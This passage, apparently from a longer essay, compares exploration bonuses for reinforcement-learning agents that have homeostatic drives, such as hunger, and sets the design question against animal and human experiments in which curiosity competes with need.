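However, it matters how the bonus measures learning. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives a bonus of 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A bonus equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the second, so the agent gets a larger bonus for the option that teaches it less.

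Despite these results, the bonuses may still be useful in practice. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a curiosity bonus, a bonus inspired by empowerment, or neither. In a MiniGrid task with three rooms, the average time to success was 6.7 million frames without a bonus, 0.67 million with the empowerment bonus and 0.33 million with curiosity. In KeyCorridor, which agents solve quickly even without a bonus, all three averages were between 0.21 and 0.28 million. In MiniGrid, the agent can control doors and keys, which also lead to the goal. In the alarm machine, what the agent can control is unrelated to what it doesn't know.

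The count results are consistent with each other for a similar reason. In MiniGrid, unvisited rooms offer more novelty than a familiar television, whereas the alarm machine offers almost nothing new once the agent has inspected it.

### What carries over to an agent with a drive

The reward for reaching the goal in the nine-room maze was as large at the end of training as at the start, which may be why some agents eventually learned to go there. A noisy television can slow such a task agent down, but it can stop a homeostatic agent from ever resting. Once the homeostatic agent has eaten, it has no reward comparable to the maze goal to pursue, so even a tiny bonus from the television can keep it watching.

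Whether the agent also goes hungry depends largely on how far the noise is from its food, as in the two-place world. A bonus for turning on the spot is less likely to cause hunger, because the agent can collect it beside its food.

A homeostatic agent's own body can also be a source of noise. If its energy use varies at random, or its energy gauge is unreliable, a prediction-error bonus that includes internal variables will never fade. The agent might seek out conditions that make its body least predictable. If meals vary randomly in size, each one produces a new prediction error, and the bonus acts like the constant extra reward for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The agent would then tend to overeat.

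Curiosity sometimes protects an agent from death. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in video games, the agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times. If each new life began in an unfamiliar place, the agents would lose this reason to avoid death, because dying would show them something new. Curiosity may also fail to keep an agent away from danger. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recall that agents with random network distillation stayed next to hazards because such moments were rare.

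Information gain looks safest for an agent with a drive, because the agent can run out of things to learn. If the agent in the alarm example received β per bit, its expected bonuses could total at most 2β. By the general bound, the extra discounted deviation would be at most 2β/(1 − γ), or 2 at γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01. Prediction-error bonuses from the active display have no such limit. But the theorem assumes exact beliefs over a known set of worlds, and practical methods such as VIME only approximate those beliefs.

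None of these experiments shows how to weigh a bonus against a drive. The coefficients that worked in MiniGrid ranged from 1 to 0.000001, and they balanced the bonus against a task reward that doesn't satiate. Testing many more such tasks wouldn't solve this, because the reward for eating changes with hunger. Suppose a television gives a bonus of 0.05 per step at γ = 0.99, so that watching it forever is worth 5. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent should never leave the television, however long it has been watching. A homeostatic agent gets hungrier as it watches, and once its drive reaches 6, a full meal gives a reward of 6. It can also return to the television afterward, because eating doesn't end the episode. Immediately after eating, however, another meal is worth nothing, so even a bonus far too small to distract the task agent would be enough to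 send the homeostatic agent back to the television. A weighting based on the MiniGrid results would therefore overestimate the bonus's influence on a very hungry agent and underestimate its influence on a fed one.

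## Novelty against need in people and animals

Animals regulate their bodies and are also interested in new things, so they already combine a drive with something like an exploration bonus. Psychologists argued about how the two fit together long before anyone built a homeostatic agent. Much of the argument concerned Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which Keramati and Gutkin later used as the basis for their definition of reward.

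Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes Hull's theory and its problems. Hull held that all motivation starts with needs related to survival and reproduction, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Actions that reduce one of these drives become more likely. A signal that regularly comes before food can also become rewarding, which is called secondary reinforcement.

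According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), drive theories couldn't explain why animals seemed to play and explore spontaneously, without any outside reward. A defender of Hull could reply that exploring had become a secondary reward because it had led to food in the past. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Second, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding. An agent trained only on drive reduction might learn to value doors because some of them led to food, but it should lose interest after opening enough doors with nothing behind them.

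### Rats and monkeys that worked to explore

*Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) reprints an experiment by H. W. Nissen that tested whether rats would accept pain to explore. Nissen used 20 male rats, about 185 days old, and tried to leave them with no other reason to act. They always had food and water, their cages had plenty of room for exercise, and they had lived apart from females for about 35 days, after which the sex drive of male rats is fairly low.

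A rat had to cross an electrified grid to reach the new place, a maze-like box with a floor of 32 four-inch squares. The box contained wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. Nissen reasoned that a merely restless rat would have no reason to put up with repeated shocks to reach a place that was good for exploring. He compared his rats with others that had only a small, empty compartment on the far side. Warden attributed the difference in behaviour to the appeal of the box.

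The box was also several times larger than the usual compartment, so a rat that crossed had more room to run as well as more to investigate. The large home cages should have reduced the appeal of the extra space, but an empty box of the same size would have been a better control.

Experiments with monkeys avoided that problem. Barto describes a 1950 study by Harlow, Harlow and Meyer in which rhesus monkeys spent many hours on a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without error, although they got no food or water for it. In a 1954 study by Butler and Harlow, monkeys in a dimly lit enclosure could work to look through a door into the next room. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure on the study, they quickly learned to solve puzzles to open the door, and a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit. The monkeys were working to see the fruit, not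 to eat it, so this doesn't show that curiosity is stronger than hunger.

### A need for novelty or a separate motive

One way to save Hull's theory was to add curiosity to its list of drives. Harlow and his colleagues did this by proposing a "manipulation drive" to explain the puzzle-solving. Exploring would then be rewarding because it reduces a drive, as eating does.

Robert White argued in 1959 that treating exploration as a drive would stretch the idea of a drive until it meant very little. In Barto's summary of his case, exploration serves no need of the body's tissues, and it tends to tail off gradually instead of ending in a definite act like eating. An animal that seeks out novelty also seems to increase its curiosity drive, and finds the increase rewarding. White preferred to treat exploration, manipulation and play as parts of a separate motive, a general urge to deal effectively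 with the environment.

In reinforcement-learning terms, an added curiosity drive is an exploration need, like the artificial one in Metoyer's agents. White's motive is closer to a fading exploration bonus, because it serves no bodily need and weakens gradually.

White's point about increasing the drive is a serious objection to one version of the curiosity drive. Suppose seeing a strange object raises an animal's curiosity by 1, and inspecting the object one step later lowers it by 1. With drive-reduction reward and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, so the animal should avoid strange objects. The objection doesn't apply if the need grows with time spent among familiar things and novelty can only reduce it.

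The best evidence for such a need comes from people. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes an experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott, who paid college students $20 a day, plus room and board, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch as little as possible. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Some could ask for a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might request it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. One man who needed the money left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

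The craving looks like a need, because it grew with deprivation and could outweigh a large payment. A fading bonus might also explain it, if the situation was interesting at first and then became familiar. But a need that has built up for days should make people explore more than usual once they get out, while a bonus shouldn't. Hebb mentions only that the students' motivation for study and similar activities was disturbed for a day or more, which doesn't settle the question.

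Nissen guessed that living in very uniform surroundings had probably weakened his rats' tendency to explore, since exploring had never brought them any particular reward. A need for novelty should instead have been strong in these rats, because they had had so little to explore. Comparing them with a second group raised in more varied cages would have tested his guess.

Other psychologists took a middle position, that animals prefer a certain level of novelty or complexity. Barto describes a 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise, who put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, vertical stripes flicker past while horizontal ones hardly change. Rats that began by preferring the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but the reverse shift was rare. When the choice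 was between horizontal stripes and a plain wall, rats shifted towards the stripes, so they did not simply prefer vertical lines.

Dember and Earl proposed that an animal prefers things slightly more complex than it is used to, and that experience raises this preferred level. In effect, exploration would have a moving setpoint. An agent built this way would avoid overwhelming novelty but would be hard to satisfy, because its setpoint would rise each time it mastered a level of complexity.

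### When hunger and curiosity compete

The important cases for a homeostatic agent with an exploration bonus are those in which an animal could eat or explore but can't do both at once. Nissen mentions a common observation, recorded by the psychologist J. F. Dashiell, that even a hungry rat will leave its food alone until it has investigated a rearranged nest box. In his own work on the sex drive, Nissen found that vigorous males in an unfamiliar place usually explored before they tried to mate, sometimes for ten minutes or more. Hebb cites unpublished work by Mahut and Havelka in which rats very often passed up a short, direct path to food for a longer, variable one that involved a search.

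Hunger can also suppress exploration. Portland State University's *Human Motivation* describes a 1968 study by Porter, Madison and Senkowski, who varied how long rats went without food. Hungrier rats explored a runway less and behaved more directly.

These findings can be reconciled if exploring has a roughly fixed value that the deviation cost, (1 − γ)D, has to exceed. That cost rises with hunger, as Porter and colleagues' result suggests, but it is small for any one step, so a rat loses little by spending a few minutes on a strange nest box first. A runway is also probably less interesting than a rearranged home. But a rat that inspects its surroundings before eating may instead be checking for danger, in which case it is putting one need before another and no bonus is involved.

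Some psychologists thought hunger mainly interrupted exploration. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in a history of motivation theories, trace this idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that animals are naturally active and inclined to explore. White later wrote that the urge to explore fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis." The agent in the earlier example, which makes trips from home and has a small persistent bonus, follows much the same pattern.

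To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary hunger and novelty independently and record how hungry the animal lets itself become. If exploration is a need, rats kept in dull cages should put off eating longer than rats kept in varied ones, and this difference should shrink once both groups have explored. If exploration is driven by a persistent bonus, both groups should keep leaving their food as long as new things appear.

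### People searching for money

Experiments with people give more precise estimates of the value of novelty, although they usually use money instead of food. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008), 15 adults repeatedly chose among four landscape pictures, each with a fixed chance of winning £1. The researchers had shown them half of the pictures beforehand. New pictures were no more likely to win than familiar ones, and the participants knew equally little about the chances of both.

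The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices and found that participants behaved as if a new picture was worth £0.41 before they had tried it and a familiar one £0.37, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. Participants took home only 20% of their winnings, so the bonus was worth less than a penny in real money. It varied a lot between people, and some preferred familiar pictures. Brain scans linked the bonus to activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to reward. Wang, Lak and colleagues have since proposed a model of how brief dopamine signals for novelty could guide exploration, in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024).

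This bonus is an optimistic first guess, which experience with the picture then corrects. The bonus therefore fades, and it is mild because it changes where learning starts without changing what the person is trying to earn. However, it could keep returning in this experiment, since the program regularly replaced old pictures with others.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more persistent effect. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on one of three disks below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the task was to reach any goal five times. Six images formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that led back to the start. The remaining 50 worked like a noisy television with a remote control. One disk below the fourth image on the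 path led to a random image among these 50. From there, two disks led to another random image in the group, and the third always led back to the path.

The researchers arranged the network so that each person would almost certainly reach the same goal every time. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19, and 4 francs for 17. After the first success, someone who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better goal, but someone who had found 4 had none. Modirshanechi and colleagues call the expectation of finding something better "reward optimism".

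People with more reason for optimism searched for longer and spent more of their time among the random images. The 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less from the second round to the fifth, although they could in principle have worked out that the random images led nowhere. Even in the 4-franc group, some people kept exploring them. Getting lost doesn't seem to explain this, because when participants drew a map at the end, at least 75% got each link on the main path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

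The researchers then compared four learning models. All four had a set of values for money, and the first three also had one for an intrinsic reward. The probability of an action depended on a weighted sum of the two values.

| Model | Intrinsic reward | Does it fade among the random images? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Minus the log of the image's share of all visits so far | No |
| Surprise | Minus the log of the image's probability, given the previous image and action | No |
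| Information gain | Size of the change in the person's estimate of where an action leads | Yes |
| No intrinsic reward | None, but hopeful first guesses about money | The hope fades with experience |

The novelty model fitted most people best, and information gain came second. The novelty model was also the best fit within each of the three groups. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

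Novelty here depends on an image's share of visits rather than the number of visits. If someone divides half of their steps equally among the 50 random images, each image has a 1% share and a novelty of about 4.6, whether the person has taken a thousand steps or a hundred thousand. Between those two points, a bonus of 1/√N would shrink to a tenth of its size. The model that best describes these people therefore has a persistent bonus. Contrary to the familiar advice, an agent built to match it would not be protected by novelty wearing off.

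The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think. They also let the weights on money and novelty differ between the groups, so the role of optimism is partly built into the model. The behavioural differences are better evidence for that role, but they depend on which participants were counted. The researchers excluded four people, three from the 4-franc group and one from the 3-franc group, as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions. If these people were exploring, excluding them made exploration without a financial motive look rarer than it was.

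Money is also a poor substitute for food, because an animal gets hungrier while it explores away from food. Participants' pay depended only on which goals they reached, so exploring the images took time but didn't reduce it, and a very small exploration bonus could have been enough to distract them. The results don't show how long people would have explored if each click had made them a little hungrier. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest adding time or action costs in future work, which would partly address this.

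### From animals to engineered agents

The animal and human studies make it likely that both kinds of motive exist in the same creature, and that either hunger or curiosity can displace the other for a while. They can't show that an engineered agent would strike a similar balance, since evolution has had a long time to adjust how much animals value novelty and when. Wittmann and colleagues point out that rats avoid unfamiliar foods, presumably because of the risk of illness, and that fear can make animals avoid novelty in general. A standard exploration bonus has no such exceptions, so it would reward an agent for tasting something new even if the last new thing had poisoned it.

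Animals may also adjust to a change in need faster than a trained agent can. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. The rats that were tested after eating slowed down immediately, although they had never experienced the food in that alley as less rewarding. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that had always been hungry there might keep running at full speed until it had overeaten often enough to learn to slow down.
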